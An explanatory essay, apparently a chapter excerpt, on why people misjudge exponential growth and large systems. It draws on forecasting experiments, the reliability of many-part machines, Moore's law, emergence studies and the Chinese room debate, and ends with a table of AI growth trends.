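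Harvey and Reimers tested anchoring directly in experiments on "trend damping", the tendency to make forecasts flatter than the trend in the data. People made forecasts that were too steep when a series had a shallow slope or was slowing down. Anchoring can't explain this, because adjusting too little from the last value can only make a forecast too flat. It also can't explain why Ciccione and colleagues found almost no bias when people extended linear trends. Anchoring may contribute to the error in steep series, but it can't be the general cause.

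Harvey and Reimers concluded that people have adapted to the growth and decay typical of their surroundings, and underestimate trends steeper than that. Keren's inflation data are consistent with this. Jones points out that Keren's Canadian subjects consistently made forecasts below a quadratic curve fitted to the prices, while his Israeli subjects, who had lived through high inflation, consistently made forecasts above it. Canadians and Israelis may differ in other ways, so this is only suggestive.

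In function-learning experiments, where people learn from examples how one quantity depends on another, they tend to favour straight lines. DeLosh, Busemeyer and McDaniel (1997), in *Extrapolation*, trained people on pairs of bar lengths related by a linear, exponential or quadratic function, then tested them on lengths outside the range they had practised. People differed a great deal in how they extended the quadratic, and some followed the curve closely, so the preference for straight lines is not a fixed limit on what people can learn.

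Linear relations are easier to learn than curved ones. *Interaction between prior knowledge and type of nonlinear relationship on function learning*, a doctoral thesis, reports that people tended to fall back on prior knowledge when they extrapolated, even after they had learned the training function very well. This suggests that forecasters may know that past data follow a curve and still straighten it when they extend it.

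Psychologists have also shown this preference for straight lines by passing a relation between two quantities down a chain of learners. The first person studies examples and is then tested on new ones, and those answers become the next person's examples. Small individual preferences accumulate along the chain. Within a few learners, the chains mostly settle on a rising straight line, even when they began with a curve or random points.

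This evidence shows that people often default to straight lines, but the learners were relating two lengths and were not given a growth rate. The falling series, where a straight line would soon have gone below zero, also fit this explanation poorly. Perhaps people abandon the straight line when it gives an impossible answer.

Schools spend years teaching pupils that twice as many apples cost twice as much. The education researchers De Bock, Van Dooren and Verschaffel have studied how pupils apply this proportional reasoning to problems where it fails. If the side of a square field triples, for example, the farmer needs nine times as much fertiliser, but many pupils answer three times.

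People who apply the rule to growth expect twice the time, or twice the rate, to give twice the increase. This is simple interest, so they would answer savings questions the same way as people who neglect compounding. The rule may be the reason people neglect it. Researchers could test this by giving the same people area problems and interest problems, and checking whether those who triple the fertiliser are also those with an α of zero. Until someone does that, the link between the classroom error and exponential-growth bias is plausible but unproven.

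### Misreading the rate and failing to compound it

Two different mistakes can produce similar underestimates of exponential growth. A quantity that doubles every four months grows from 1 to 64 in two years. A forecaster who compounds correctly but thinks the quantity grows by 50% every four months predicts 1.5^6, or about 11. A forecaster who knows that it grows by 100% every four months but adds 1 each time instead of compounding predicts 7.

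Asking both forecasters to work forward one period at a time would tell them apart. The first would give 1.5, 2.25, 3.4 and so on, reaching 11 again. The second would double the latest figure six times and reach 64.

Wagenaar and his colleagues asked people to extrapolate number series, either year by year or in a single jump. Those who went year by year did no better, and at every step they multiplied by the same number, which was too small. Wagenaar and Timmers considered this the most direct evidence that people use the correct rule with the wrong growth rate.

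People can misjudge exponential growth even when recalling past figures, before they make any forecast. In March 2020, Lammers, Crusius and Gast asked people how many coronavirus cases there had been on each of the previous five days (*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, 2020). The average guesses rose in almost a straight line. They were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and they understated the growth over the period by 46%. Some participants may not have followed the figures. Even so, people who remember past growth as nearly linear don't have the correct growth rate to base a forecast on.

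In Levy and Tasoff's model, working one period at a time should remove the error when the rate is known, but people don't seem to do this unprompted. One question compared savings that grow for ten periods with savings that grow for nine. The difference is a single period of interest, so the problem needs no compounding. Only 19% of subjects got it right, about the same as on the other questions, and 67% erred in the direction expected if they neglected compounding.

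The two errors need different remedies. Someone who misreads the growth rate needs to measure it, because more careful arithmetic can't correct a wrong rate. Once they know the rate, they need to calculate the result, by formula or period by period, and more data about past growth won't help. Someone who reads a published doubling time and then guesses where the trend will be in five years has the rate but has skipped the calculation.

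Some people also make arithmetic mistakes. A third of the answers to Levy and Tasoff's questions about regular saving were lower than the sum of the deposits. Ignoring interest can't explain these answers, because someone who ignored it completely would still give the sum of the deposits. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, Cordes, Foltice and Langer (2019) likewise attribute errors in such tasks to a mixture of arithmetic and conceptual problems. A calculator can prevent the arithmetic mistakes, but only if the person using it knows that the growth has to be compounded.

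## What happens to a machine's abilities as components are added?

Proportional reasoning works well for simple machines. A lever multiplies force by the ratio of its two arms, so a crowbar whose long arm is 15 times its short arm turns a push of 10 kilograms into a lift of 150. A pulley system multiplies force by the number of rope segments supporting the load. With four segments, and ignoring friction, a person can lift 100 kilograms with a pull of 25, but must pull four metres of rope for every metre the load rises. The arms and rope segments are easy to see, and doubling the arm ratio or the number of segments doubles the force.

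A machine made of switches has no such visible ratio. As its component count (the number of elementary parts) rises, some of its properties grow much faster than that count, and the chance that all the parts work falls.

### Pairs and states

Each of n parts can pair with n − 1 others. Multiplying n by n − 1 counts every pair twice, so there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. For large n this is close to a power law with an exponent of 2.

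The number of states grows exponentially with the number of parts. Each extra switch, for example, doubles the number of states, because every earlier state can occur with the new switch on or off, so n switches have 2^n states. The last column of the table gives the chance that every part works if each one works with probability 0.9999 and failures are independent.

| Parts, n | Pairs | States | Chance that all parts work |
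|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 1,024 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 4,950 | about 10^30 | 99% |
| 300 | 44,850 | about 10^90 | 97% |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | about 10^301 | 90% |
| 10,000 | about 50 million | about 10^3,010 | 37% |
| 100,000 | about 5 billion | about 10^30,103 | 0.005% |

If the number of parts itself doubles every two years, the pairs roughly quadruple in that time and the number of states is squared.

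### Why a count of states is not a measure of ability

A wall of 300 light switches that connect to nothing has about 10^90 possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, but all it can do is store 300 bits, or about 37 letters of text at eight bits each. The switches could hold any of 10^90 different messages, but only one at a time. Going from 300 switches to 600 squares the number of states but only doubles the storage, to 75 letters.

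The number of possible behaviours grows faster still. *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (von Neumann, 1952) counts the possible behaviours of a device with n on-off inputs and one output. There are 2^n input combinations, and the output can be on or off for each, which makes 2^(2^n) possible behaviours. That is 16 for two inputs and about 4.3 billion for five. A particular circuit's wiring determines which one of these behaviours it has.

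Engineers can build any of these behaviours from a single kind of part, such as a switch whose output is off only when both of its inputs are on. One box of these switches might therefore add numbers while another with the same number of switches does nothing useful. In a programmable computer, the contents of the memory determine the behaviour, so changing it requires no rewiring. Adding memory helps unevenly, because a program that doesn't fit may not run at all, and once it fits, more memory may make no difference.

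Adding components can also achieve surprisingly little. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) describes a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. Someone searching blindly would have to try half of the 100^10 combinations on average, or 5 × 10^19. If the lock is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, about 50 tries per dial are enough, or 500 altogether.

With 1,000 times as many components, all working in parallel, a machine that searches blindly could open a safe with one more dial in the same time, but not two more, because each dial multiplies the work by 100. Listening for the clicks cuts the work by a factor of 10^17 and requires adding only a microphone. How much ability extra components add depends on the task and the method, so people have to measure it, as AI researchers do when they fit scaling laws to neural networks.

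### Hierarchy

Simon describes a complex system as "a large number of parts that interact in a nonsimple way". He argues that such systems are usually hierarchies, in which the parts form subsystems and the subsystems form larger ones. He illustrates this with a parable about two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches have 1,000 parts each.

In Simon's parable of two watchmakers, Tempus builds each watch in one go, and the unfinished watch falls apart if he stops to answer the phone. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten units into a larger one, and joins ten of those into a watch. When he is interrupted, he loses only the unit he is working on. Simon assumed a 1% chance of interruption at each step and calculated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long as Hora to finish a watch.

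That figure is wrong, as the computer scientist Saltzer (1996), in *Suggestions for classroom discussion*, explains to students at MIT. If p is the chance of interruption, adding the last of k parts takes 1/(1 − p) attempts on average, and each attempt requires the other k − 1 parts to be in place. Writing T for 1/(1 − p) and S_k for the expected number of steps needed to assemble k parts gives:

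**S_k = T(1 + S_(k−1)), so S_k = (T^k − 1)/p**

With a 1% chance of interruption at each step (p = 0.01), Tempus needs about 2,316,000 steps to finish a watch. Hora makes 111 assemblies of ten pieces, each taking about 10.6 steps, for a total of 1,174. Tempus therefore needs 1,973 times as many steps as Hora. Simon mistakenly used the work lost per interruption instead of the work lost per finished assembly.

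His argument still holds after the correction. For a large watch, Tempus's expected work grows exponentially, doubling with about every 69 extra parts, while Hora's grows roughly in proportion to the number of parts. Without interruptions, Tempus would be slightly faster, because his watch takes 1,000 steps and Hora's takes 1,110.

Hierarchy also reduces the number of interactions a designer has to consider. A thousand parts have 499,500 pairs. In Hora's watch, each of the 111 assemblies contains ten pieces and therefore 45 pairs. That makes 4,995 pairs in total, or 1% as many. The designer can ignore the other 99% only if parts in different assemblies barely affect each other.

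Simon calls such systems "nearly decomposable" and compares them to an insulated building with thick walls between rooms and thin partitions within each room. If the temperatures start out uneven, each room settles to a single temperature within hours, while the whole building takes days to even out. After the first few hours, one thermometer per room is enough to describe the building's temperatures.

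It is debatable how many real systems are like this. In an introduction to a reprint of Simon's paper, the philosopher Paul Cilliers calls the assumption "a little optimistic", because the connections that cut across a hierarchy are nonlinear and their effects are hard to predict. Saltzer mentions the weather and the World Wide Web as large systems without a natural hierarchy. He adds that a hierarchical design may need more components, and that the right hierarchy can be very hard to find among thousands of plausible wrong ones. Simon's case is strongest for machines that people assemble piece by piece, since their designers can choose where to put the boundaries between parts.

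### The tyranny of numbers

If a machine needs all n of its parts and each works independently with probability p, the machine works with probability p^n. At p = 0.9999, a machine with 10,000 parts works 37% of the time, and one with 100,000 parts works about once in 22,000 attempts. To make the larger machine work 99% of the time, its builders would have to reduce the failure rate of each part from one in 10,000 to about one in ten million.

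Engineers in the 1950s faced a practical version of this problem. Transistors had made it possible to design circuits with thousands of components, but workers had to solder them together by hand, which raised costs and added many points where a circuit could fail (Los Angeles Times, 2000). A component has at least two leads, so a circuit with 10,000 components has about 20,000 joints, and each joint is effectively another part that has to work.

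Jack Morton of Bell Labs called this the "tyranny of numbers" in 1957. Charles Phipps, who worked on the business strategy for integrated circuits at Texas Instruments, summarises Morton's warning in *Need for miniaturization and invention of the silicon integrated circuit* (2008). Morton warned that the industry would soon see equipment fail more and more often, and he blamed loosely controlled manufacturing and the many places where different materials met.

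### Redundancy

Von Neumann had already shown that reliable machines could be built from unreliable parts. In his simplest scheme, three copies of a unit receive the same input and a voting device passes on the majority's answer. If each copy fails independently with probability η, the majority is wrong when two or three copies fail:

**3η²(1 − η) + η³ = 3η² − 2η³**

For units that fail 1% of the time, this gives 0.03%.

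Whether copying makes a machine more reliable depends on what the engineer copies. The machine with 10,000 parts fails 63% of the time, and a vote among three such machines fails 69% of the time, because each machine is more likely to fail than to work. Tripling each part separately, with voters that never fail, cuts the failure rate to about 0.03%.

The voter that picks the majority output can also fail. If it gives the wrong output with probability ε, and each of the three units fails with probability η, the probability of error is ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³). When the voter and the units each fail 1% of the time, the error is 1.03%, slightly worse than one unit without a voter. Von Neumann showed that repeated voting can't keep errors under control if ε is one-sixth or more. His full construction with triple copies works only if ε is below 0.73%, and it roughly triples the number of parts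 for every successive step in the calculation, so 160 steps require about 2 × 10^76 times as many parts.

Von Neumann's other method, multiplexing, uses fewer parts. It replaces each wire with a bundle of wires, which means "yes" if at least 93% of them are on and "no" if at most 7% are. Extra stages push each bundle back towards all on or all off before errors build up. Von Neumann estimated that, with parts that fail 0.5% of the time, a bundle of 1,000 wires would malfunction in 2.7% of operations, a bundle of 5,000 in four per million, and a bundle of 20,000 in fewer than one in 10^18. The error rate falls roughly exponentially as the bundle grows.

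Even so, a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would have needed bundles of about 14,000 lines to run for eight hours between errors. Von Neumann considered this impractical with the technology of the time. He also admitted that his assumption of a constant, independent error rate was unrealistic. A power cut, for example, stops all three copies of a unit at once, so voting can't help.

### The integrated circuit

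The industry instead avoided the wiring problem by putting whole circuits, including their connections, on a single chip. Jack Kilby joined Texas Instruments in May 1958, and by the end of July he had worked out how to form all the elements of a circuit in a single piece of silicon. He built a working circuit from germanium on 12 September, according to the Computer History Museum's *1958*, but it still needed fine wires between its elements. Robert Noyce, at rival Fairchild, proposed printing the connections in metal on the chip's surface.

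Manufacturers could then make all the components and connections together, so the numbers of production steps and hand-soldered joints inside the circuit no longer rose with the number of components. In 1965 Gordon Moore, head of research at Fairchild, wrote that complete circuits in the Apollo programme were as reliable as the best individual transistors. The formula p^n still applied, but p had risen enough to offset the larger n.

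Customers were slow to accept the new circuits. Phipps recalls that critics regularly attacked them for the lack of data on cost, yield and performance, and that in 1960 Texas Instruments sold between two and six evaluation units a month. Its managers couldn't say whether digital circuits would make up 20% or 50% of all circuits in ten years, or whether integrated circuits would take 30% or 70% of the market. Digital circuits passed 50% in 1968. In his Nobel lecture, *Turning Potential into Realities*, Kilby (2000) said that people had done far more with integrated circuits than anyone, himself included, had imagined in 1958.

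### Moore's forecast

In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) forecast the number of components per chip that would give the lowest cost per component. That number was about 50 at the time. Putting more components on a chip spreads the cost of the silicon and the package over more of them, but it also makes a defect more likely.

A simplified model shows how the two effects produce a minimum cost per component. Suppose every chip costs the same amount C to make, each component works with probability p, and a chip is worthless unless all n components work. The cost per usable component is then C/(np^n), which is lowest when n = −1/ln p, or approximately 1 divided by the defect rate. The minimum is at 50 components when the defect rate is about 2% per component. Moving it to 65,000 components requires a defect rate 1,300 times lower.

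In 1965, Moore predicted that the number of components on a chip would reach 65,000 by 1975. The Computer History Museum's *1965* describes how he drew a line through five points from 1959 to 1964 and extended it to 1975, with the number of components doubling every year. Sixteen doublings from a single component in 1959 give about 65,000. Linear extrapolation from 50 components in 1965, adding the last year's increase of about 25 each year, would have given 300.

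He also gave an intermediate forecast of about 1,000 components for 1970, which isn't on the same line. Going from 50 to 1,000 in five years takes 4.3 doublings, and going from 1,000 to 65,000 in the next five takes six. Moore also gave engineering reasons for his forecast. He calculated that 65,000 components would fit in about a quarter of a square inch with existing manufacturing tolerances, and argued that better yields required only engineering effort, not new basic research.

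The forecast turned out roughly right. In 1975 Moore, by then at Intel, revised it to a doubling every two years, because part of the earlier growth had come from reducing wasted space between components, and little of that space remained.

Intel's 4004 processor of 1971 had about 2,300 transistors. Nvidia's Rubin processor, presented in January 2026, has 336 billion, on two large pieces of silicon in one package. The count doubled 27 times in 55 years, or once every two years. If it had doubled every year, it would be about 250 million times higher. These counts are for leading processors, so they aren't quite the same measure as Moore's, which was for the lowest-cost chip.

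A processor's speed on a single task has not kept pace with its transistor count. Heat stopped the rapid rise in clock speeds in the mid-2000s, although Moore had expected heat to be manageable because a flat chip has a cooling surface close to every component. Designers began using many of the extra transistors to put more processing units on each chip.

Adding units helps only with work that the units can share. If a fraction s of a task has to run in sequence, N units complete the task 1/(s + (1 − s)/N) times as fast as one unit does, a relation called Amdahl's law. With s = 5%, 20 units are about ten times as fast as one, and the speedup can't exceed 20 times however many units are added.

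### "More Is Different"

Doing the same task faster is a change in quantity. In *More Is Different*, the physicist Anderson (1972) argues that large collections of simple parts can also behave in new ways. He accepts that everything obeys the same fundamental laws, but denies that knowing those laws is enough to work out what large systems will do.

His simplest example is a series of molecules. In ammonia, a nitrogen atom sits on one side of a triangle of hydrogen atoms and passes through it and back about 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide, which has the same shape and is twice as heavy, inverts at a tenth of that rate. Nobody has observed inversion in phosphorus trifluoride, which is heavier still. Sugar molecules, with about 40 atoms, never switch between their left-handed and right-handed forms.

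The laws governing these molecules are the same for left and right. Ammonia has the same symmetry because it spends equal time in its two mirror-image arrangements, but a sugar molecule stays in one. Anderson calls this "broken symmetry" and finds it in crystals, magnets and superconductors, which carry electric current without resistance. In very large systems, the change from one kind of behaviour to another can be mathematically sharp, although no single atom changes its nature.

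In Anderson's series of molecules, a behaviour that the smallest one had disappears as size increases. He does not claim that large systems obey new fundamental laws or that adding parts always produces new behaviour, and he gives no rule for predicting when a new behaviour will appear or whether it will be useful. He also warns that there may be "no useful parallel" between complexity in physics and in biology or culture, except that a whole is much easier to explain from its parts than to predict from them.

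Physics offers good support for the claim about prediction. According to Anderson, physicists took 30 years to explain superconductivity after they had every fundamental law they needed. They didn't predict the effect from those laws either, since they discovered it in a laboratory in 1911, before quantum mechanics existed.

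## Why does understanding the parts not give a feel for the whole?

Systems much simpler than a superconductor also surprise people, even those who built them. *Thinking in Levels* (Wilensky and Resnick, 1999) describes a Boston science teacher, Harry, who programmed a box of simulated gas particles. The particles moved in straight lines and bounced off the walls and each other. Harry started them all at the same speed, and the average speed fell. Since the collisions conserved energy, he assumed his program had a bug.

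The average speed changed because a particle's energy depends on the square of its speed. If two equal particles both move at 10 metres a second, the squares of their speeds add up to 200. A collision can leave one moving at 14 and the other at 2. Those squares also add up to 200, so the total energy is the same, but the average speed has dropped from 10 to 8. Harry had written every rule himself and knew the formula for energy, but he still expected the average speed to stay the same.

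Someone who understands a part can predict what it will do in a given situation, but may have no feel for the whole, meaning they can't predict even roughly what many parts will do together. Psychologists have studied several reasons for this.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

People often think they understand a machine when they only know how to use it. In 2002 the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil asked participants to rate, on a seven-point scale, how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as zips and can openers. Participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of the items and rated themselves again, and the second ratings were lower. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth.

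According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later study of individual differences in the illusion of explanatory depth, people overrated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. Researchers have found the illusion in both experts and novices, and Mills and Keil (2004) studied it in children from kindergarten to fourth grade in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024) also found it in three preregistered experiments with 607 participants, reported in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*.

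One possible cause is that "How does this work?" has two meanings. Someone who asks this while connecting a phone to a speaker wants to know which buttons to press, not how short-range radio works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people asked about a mechanism may instead answer the easier question of whether they can operate the device.

The usual account of the experiment is that people discover gaps in their knowledge of a device when they write an explanation of it. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers and colleagues, 2023) casts doubt on this. In three preregistered studies, people who tried to explain one thing, such as a zip, then claimed to know less about unrelated things, such as how snow forms. They can't have discovered gaps in their knowledge of snow by thinking about zips. Perhaps the exercise makes people more modest in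 general, although that alone doesn't easily explain why their ratings fall further for devices than for recipes.

These experiments measure confidence, and a zip has few parts, so they can't show how people judge systems with billions of parts. But they suggest that feeling you understand a system is poor evidence that you can trace how its parts produce its behaviour. Someone who has read that a neural network multiplies and adds numbers may also feel they understand it.

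### A million and a billion

To judge what a billion parts might do, it helps to know how much bigger a billion is than a million. In *Estimating Large Numbers* (2013), Landy, Silbert and Goldin asked American adults to place large numbers on a line. About half spaced the numbers correctly. Nearly all the others put a million about halfway between a thousand and a billion, when it belongs about a thousandth of the way along.

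The people who made this mistake spaced numbers evenly within each half of the line, as if "thousand, million, billion" were a count like "one, two, three", so they were not using a logarithmic scale. The table shows where three methods would put some numbers on a one-metre line from a thousand to a billion.

| Method | 1 million | 10 million | 500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even spacing throughout (correct) | 1 mm | 10 mm | 500 mm |
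| Even spacing on each side of a million | 500 mm | 505 mm | 750 mm |
| Logarithmic scale | 500 mm | 667 mm | 950 mm |

Someone using the middle method sees almost no difference between 1 million and 10 million. This error may affect judgement outside the laboratory, since the people who made it were also more optimistic about political strategies that would achieve very little. Nautilus magazine reports that about 35% of participants made the error, but notes that the samples were fairly small.

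When a count doubles at a steady rate, a forecaster has to consider both how much of the time has passed and how much of the final count has been reached. Growing from a thousand to a million takes about ten doublings, and growing from a million to a billion takes another ten. A chip industry that has gone from a thousand components per chip to a million is therefore halfway to a billion in time, but has only a thousandth of the components.

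People have similar trouble with geological time. Students can usually put events in the right order but misjudge how far apart they were. In *Using analogy to learn about phenomena at scales outside human perception* (Resnick, Davatzes and colleagues, 2017), geology students drew ten timelines on a one-metre ruler, the first covering their own lives and the last covering the Earth's 4.6 billion years. On each new line, they marked where all the earlier ones would start. On the last line, the 6 million years of human evolution take up 1.3 millimetres, and recorded history takes up about a thousandth of a millimetre.

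Students who did this understood the lengths of geological periods better than students who did a conventional exercise on rock layers. The first group also got corrective feedback as they worked, which may account for some of the improvement. Either way, people can learn to compare very large numbers. Harry's mistake was different, because he knew how many particles he had but misjudged what they would do together.

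### Looking for the part in charge

When many parts produce a pattern, people tend to assume that one part is directing the rest. Wilensky and Resnick saw this when they taught students about slime mould, which lives as separate cells while food is plentiful. When food runs short, tens of thousands of cells gather into a cluster that crawls away like a single animal. Most students, when asked how they would program cells to do this, had one cell give orders to the others.

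Biologists had made the same assumption, believing for years that special "pacemaker" cells signaled the others to gather. In 1970 Keller and Segel published a model in which identical cells gathered without a leader, but other researchers went on looking for pacemakers for another decade. Evidently, knowing a lot about cells didn't keep biologists from making this mistake.

In Wilensky and Resnick's simulation, each cell moves with a little randomness, drops a chemical that evaporates, and turns towards wherever the chemical is strongest. When there are only a few cells, they just wander, because their trails fade before others can follow them. With many more cells in the same space, a few will meet by chance and leave a puddle of chemical, which attracts other cells, which add to the puddle. Clusters then form all over the screen. The rules are the same in both cases, and none of them is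 about clusters.

Wilensky and Resnick then asked about two dozen people, including researchers at MIT, what would happen if each cell had a better sense of smell. More than three-quarters got it wrong. Most expected fewer and larger clusters, reasoning that the cells were trying to get together and would now be better at it. But the clusters were smaller and more numerous, because cells with a good sense of smell quickly find a few neighbours and stay close to them.

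If people had guessed at random between the two answers, about half would have been wrong, and the chance of 19 or more wrong guesses among 24 people would have been about three in a thousand. This was an informal exercise with a small group, but it suggests people were consistently applying a wrong idea. They had taken a goal that made sense for the cluster and attributed it to the cells.

In *Commonsense Conceptions of Emergent Processes*, the psychologist Chi (2005) argues that some scientific ideas are hard to learn because people see every process as "direct". Blood circulation really is direct, since the heart pushes the blood and valves stop it flowing back. Diffusion, such as the spread of dye through water, is "emergent". The molecules all do the same kind of thing at the same time, and the spread of colour is the net result.

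Suppose a container has 1,000 dye molecules on the left and none on the right, and 10% of those on each side cross over every second. In the first second, 100 go right and none come back. When there are 600 on the left and 400 on the right, 60 go right and 40 go left, a net movement of 20. At 500 on each side, the colour stops changing, although 50 molecules still cross in each direction every second. Molecules cross at the same 10% rate throughout, but students often wrongly believe that they move towards the clear water because it is clear, and that they stop once the colour is even.

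Chi compares how well pupils learned about blood circulation and diffusion from editions of the same textbook. After reading about circulation for around two hours, 71% of 24 eighth-graders had the correct model of blood flow. In a study of diffusion, only about 3 of 100 tenth-graders understood it well after being taught it, and in another study only 1 of 252 eighth-graders did. Different researchers ran these studies and judged understanding in different ways, so we can't use the figures to work out how much harder diffusion is. Chi also shows that textbooks describe diffusion badly, with phrases such as "molecules move from areas of higher concentration", which suggest that the molecules have a direction.

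Chi's explanation fits the slime-mould answers well, because a cell that gives orders would make clustering a direct process. It fits Harry's surprise less well, because his mistake was about averages and he didn't imagine that any particle was in charge.

### Dijkstra's ratio of a billion

Computers combine enormous numbers with collective behaviour. Dijkstra (1988) argued in *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science* that computers were a "radical novelty", so different from what came before that experience and analogy mislead us about them.

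Part of Dijkstra's case was that a program spans a ratio of about a billion, from one bit to a few hundred megabytes, or from a microsecond to half an hour of computing (1.8 billion microseconds). People normally handle something that big by dividing it into levels. A town is divided into neighbourhoods, streets, buildings, walls and bricks, and different specialists look after each level. The number of levels grows roughly with the logarithm of the ratio, so if each level groups ten parts from the one below, a ratio of a billion requires nine levels. Dijkstra thought only programmers had to cover such a range with a single technology.

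He mocked the idea that a computer was a bigger and faster cash register. He said it would be more reasonable to compare a supersonic jet with a crawling baby, because their speeds differ by a factor of only a thousand.

His other argument was that computers are digital. If a violinist's finger is slightly out of place, the note is slightly out of tune. A hammer that works on the smallest and largest nails will work on those in between. But changing a single bit in a program can have drastic consequences, so we can't infer from a few tested cases what happens in the rest.

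Dijkstra offered no measurements of what programmers can imagine, and his claim that one profession has to bridge the whole ratio has weakened. Chip designers, compiler writers and application programmers now divide the levels among themselves, much as architects and brickmakers do. This makes the work manageable, but it also means nobody needs a feel for the whole range to do their job.

Dijkstra went too far in saying that small changes in computing never have small effects. Training a neural network depends on many small changes to its parameters, most of which change the output only slightly. Experience with slightly smaller versions of such a system is a better guide than his argument suggests.

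The talk caused enough controversy that the editors of *Communications of the ACM*, a leading computing journal, invited colleagues to criticise it in a published debate, *Teaching Computing Science*. Much of the controversy was about what computer science courses should contain. Dijkstra's advice about scale was to stop trying to imagine such numbers and to reason with formulas instead, as Harry did when he solved his puzzle with algebra.

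### Trivial parts and capable wholes

A large system can do impressive things even when each of its parts does something trivial. A circuit that adds numbers can be built from switches, none of which can add. No step in a chess program is much harder than comparing two numbers, yet one such program, IBM's Deep Blue, beat the world champion in a 1997 match. A person with no feel for a large system may instead argue that it can't do anything impressive because each part is trivial, but that conclusion doesn't follow.

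But some arguments from parts to wholes are sound. A chess bishop moves only diagonally, so no number of moves will take it from a white square to a black one. If no gear creates energy, no arrangement of gears will run forever while doing useful work. These arguments succeed because the limit holds however the parts are combined. Anyone who argues that a machine can't do something because of what its parts are like has to show that the limit holds in this way.

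Philosophers have denied that machines have minds by pointing to their parts. In the *Monadology* (1714), Leibniz imagined a thinking machine enlarged until a visitor could walk inside, as if into a mill. The visitor would find parts pushing one another but nothing that could explain a perception, so Leibniz concluded that no mechanism could account for perception.

In the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, from *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the parts are rules instead of moving pieces. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and receives questions in Chinese. He looks up the symbols in a rulebook and sends out the symbols it prescribes. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word. Searle concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding.

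Many critics replied that the man is only one part of the system, and that the system as a whole might understand Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors, so that the whole system was inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. His critics don't accept this, because the memorised program might support an understanding that the man has no access to.

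Searle restated the argument in *Scientific American* in January 1990. He argued that programs consist of formal rules for handling symbols, minds have meanings, and such rules are not enough to produce meanings, so programs are not enough to produce minds. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland replied in the same issue with a parody. In their version, electricity and magnetism are forces, light is luminous, and forces are not enough to produce luminosity, so light can't consist of electricity and magnetism.

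The Churchlands imagined a sceptic testing James Clerk Maxwell's theory that light is an electromagnetic wave by waving a magnet in a dark room. The room stays dark, even though the magnet does produce electromagnetic waves. Visible light oscillates about 500 trillion times a second and a hand only a few times, so the sceptic is too slow by a factor of about 10^14. We can learn nothing from the darkness about what faster waves would do. In the same way, the Churchlands argued, we can learn little about a system as large and fast as a brain from finding no understanding in a man with a rulebook.

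Searle replied that the comparison fails. Physics explains how oscillating charges cause light, so it makes sense to ask for faster oscillations. Symbols, considered only as symbols, have no causal power except to trigger the next step of the program, so he argued that adding more of them or processing them faster would make no difference.

Searle is right if no number of rules for symbols can produce meaning, just as no number of moves can take a bishop off its colour. The luminous room shows that imagining a small, slow case is weak support for that premise, though it doesn't disprove it. The Churchlands thought Searle had assumed what he needed to prove. They didn't claim that the room understands Chinese, and they had their own doubts about conventional computers. Philosophers still disagree about whether a program could understand or be conscious.

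The dispute matters much less for forecasting what machines will do. Searle stipulates that the man in the room gives perfect answers, so anyone who cites the Chinese room to show that a computer will never translate well has misread it. Leibniz didn't doubt that machines could be useful either. He designed a calculating machine, and Dijkstra credits him with the dream of symbolic calculation as an alternative to human reasoning.

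"It only predicts the next word" is a recent version of the argument from trivial parts, applied to language models. It describes the form of the output, one word at a time, but sets no obvious limit on what the words can contain. Predicting the next word of a proof may be as hard as finding the proof. Whether a particular model can do that has to be tested, because it can't be inferred from how simple the steps are or how many there are.

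### Size alone

The opposite mistake is to assume that a system will gain an ability because it is big. The wall of unconnected light switches has many possible states, but it can only store a short message. Simulated slime-mould cells cluster because they follow the chemical, and without that rule they would wander aimlessly however many there were.

Brains are another example. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues reported in 2014 that an African elephant's brain had about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a human brain. Nearly all of them were in the cerebellum, which helps control movement, and the elephant's cerebral cortex had only about a third as many neurons as ours. The location and connections of neurons clearly matter as well as their number.

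Comparing transistors with neurons is weaker still. Nvidia's Rubin processor has about four times as many transistors as a human brain has neurons, but a transistor is a switch, while a neuron can receive signals from thousands of others, so the two counts measure different things. A forecast that machines will match people in the year when some count passes that of the brain also needs an argument about what the components do and how training will organise them.

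A system's size is more useful for predicting its performance when we have measured how performance changes with size. If a method has improved steadily over many increases in scale, another increase will probably help, though even then the trend may stop.

### A hypothesis about AI forecasts

The experiments described here show that people overrate their understanding of devices, misplace large numbers and assume that leaderless systems have leaders. It is a reasonable hypothesis that these habits also distort forecasts of AI, but none of the experiments asked anyone to make such a forecast.

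The habits would distort forecasts in different directions. Someone who expects every ability to come from its own part may think a machine can do only what a programmer explicitly put into it, and so expect too little. Someone impressed by large numbers may expect too much.

An experiment could separate such errors from exponential-growth bias. Researchers could describe a past AI system to people who don't know it, then ask them to predict the abilities of a later version. Half would have to estimate how much larger the later version was, and half would be told. If the group that was told did much better, misjudged growth was probably an important part of the problem. If both groups underestimated the system by the same amount, the error would lie in predicting ability from size. Also asking everyone the slime-mould question would show whether the same people misjudge clusters and AI.

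## Which quantities in AI grow exponentially, and which do not?

Different measures of the same AI models have grown in different ways over the same few years. The computing power that companies use to train their largest models has grown exponentially, and so has the length of the software tasks the best models can complete. The best-known index of general capability has risen by roughly the same number of points each year since 2024. Benchmark percentages have followed S-curves, because they can't pass 100.

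| Measure | Shape so far | Recent figure |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of the largest language models | Exponential | about 5 times more each year |
| METR's 50% time horizon | Exponential, with faster doubling in recent years | doubles every 3 to 7 months, depending on the period |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Roughly linear since 2024 | 14 to 15 points a year |
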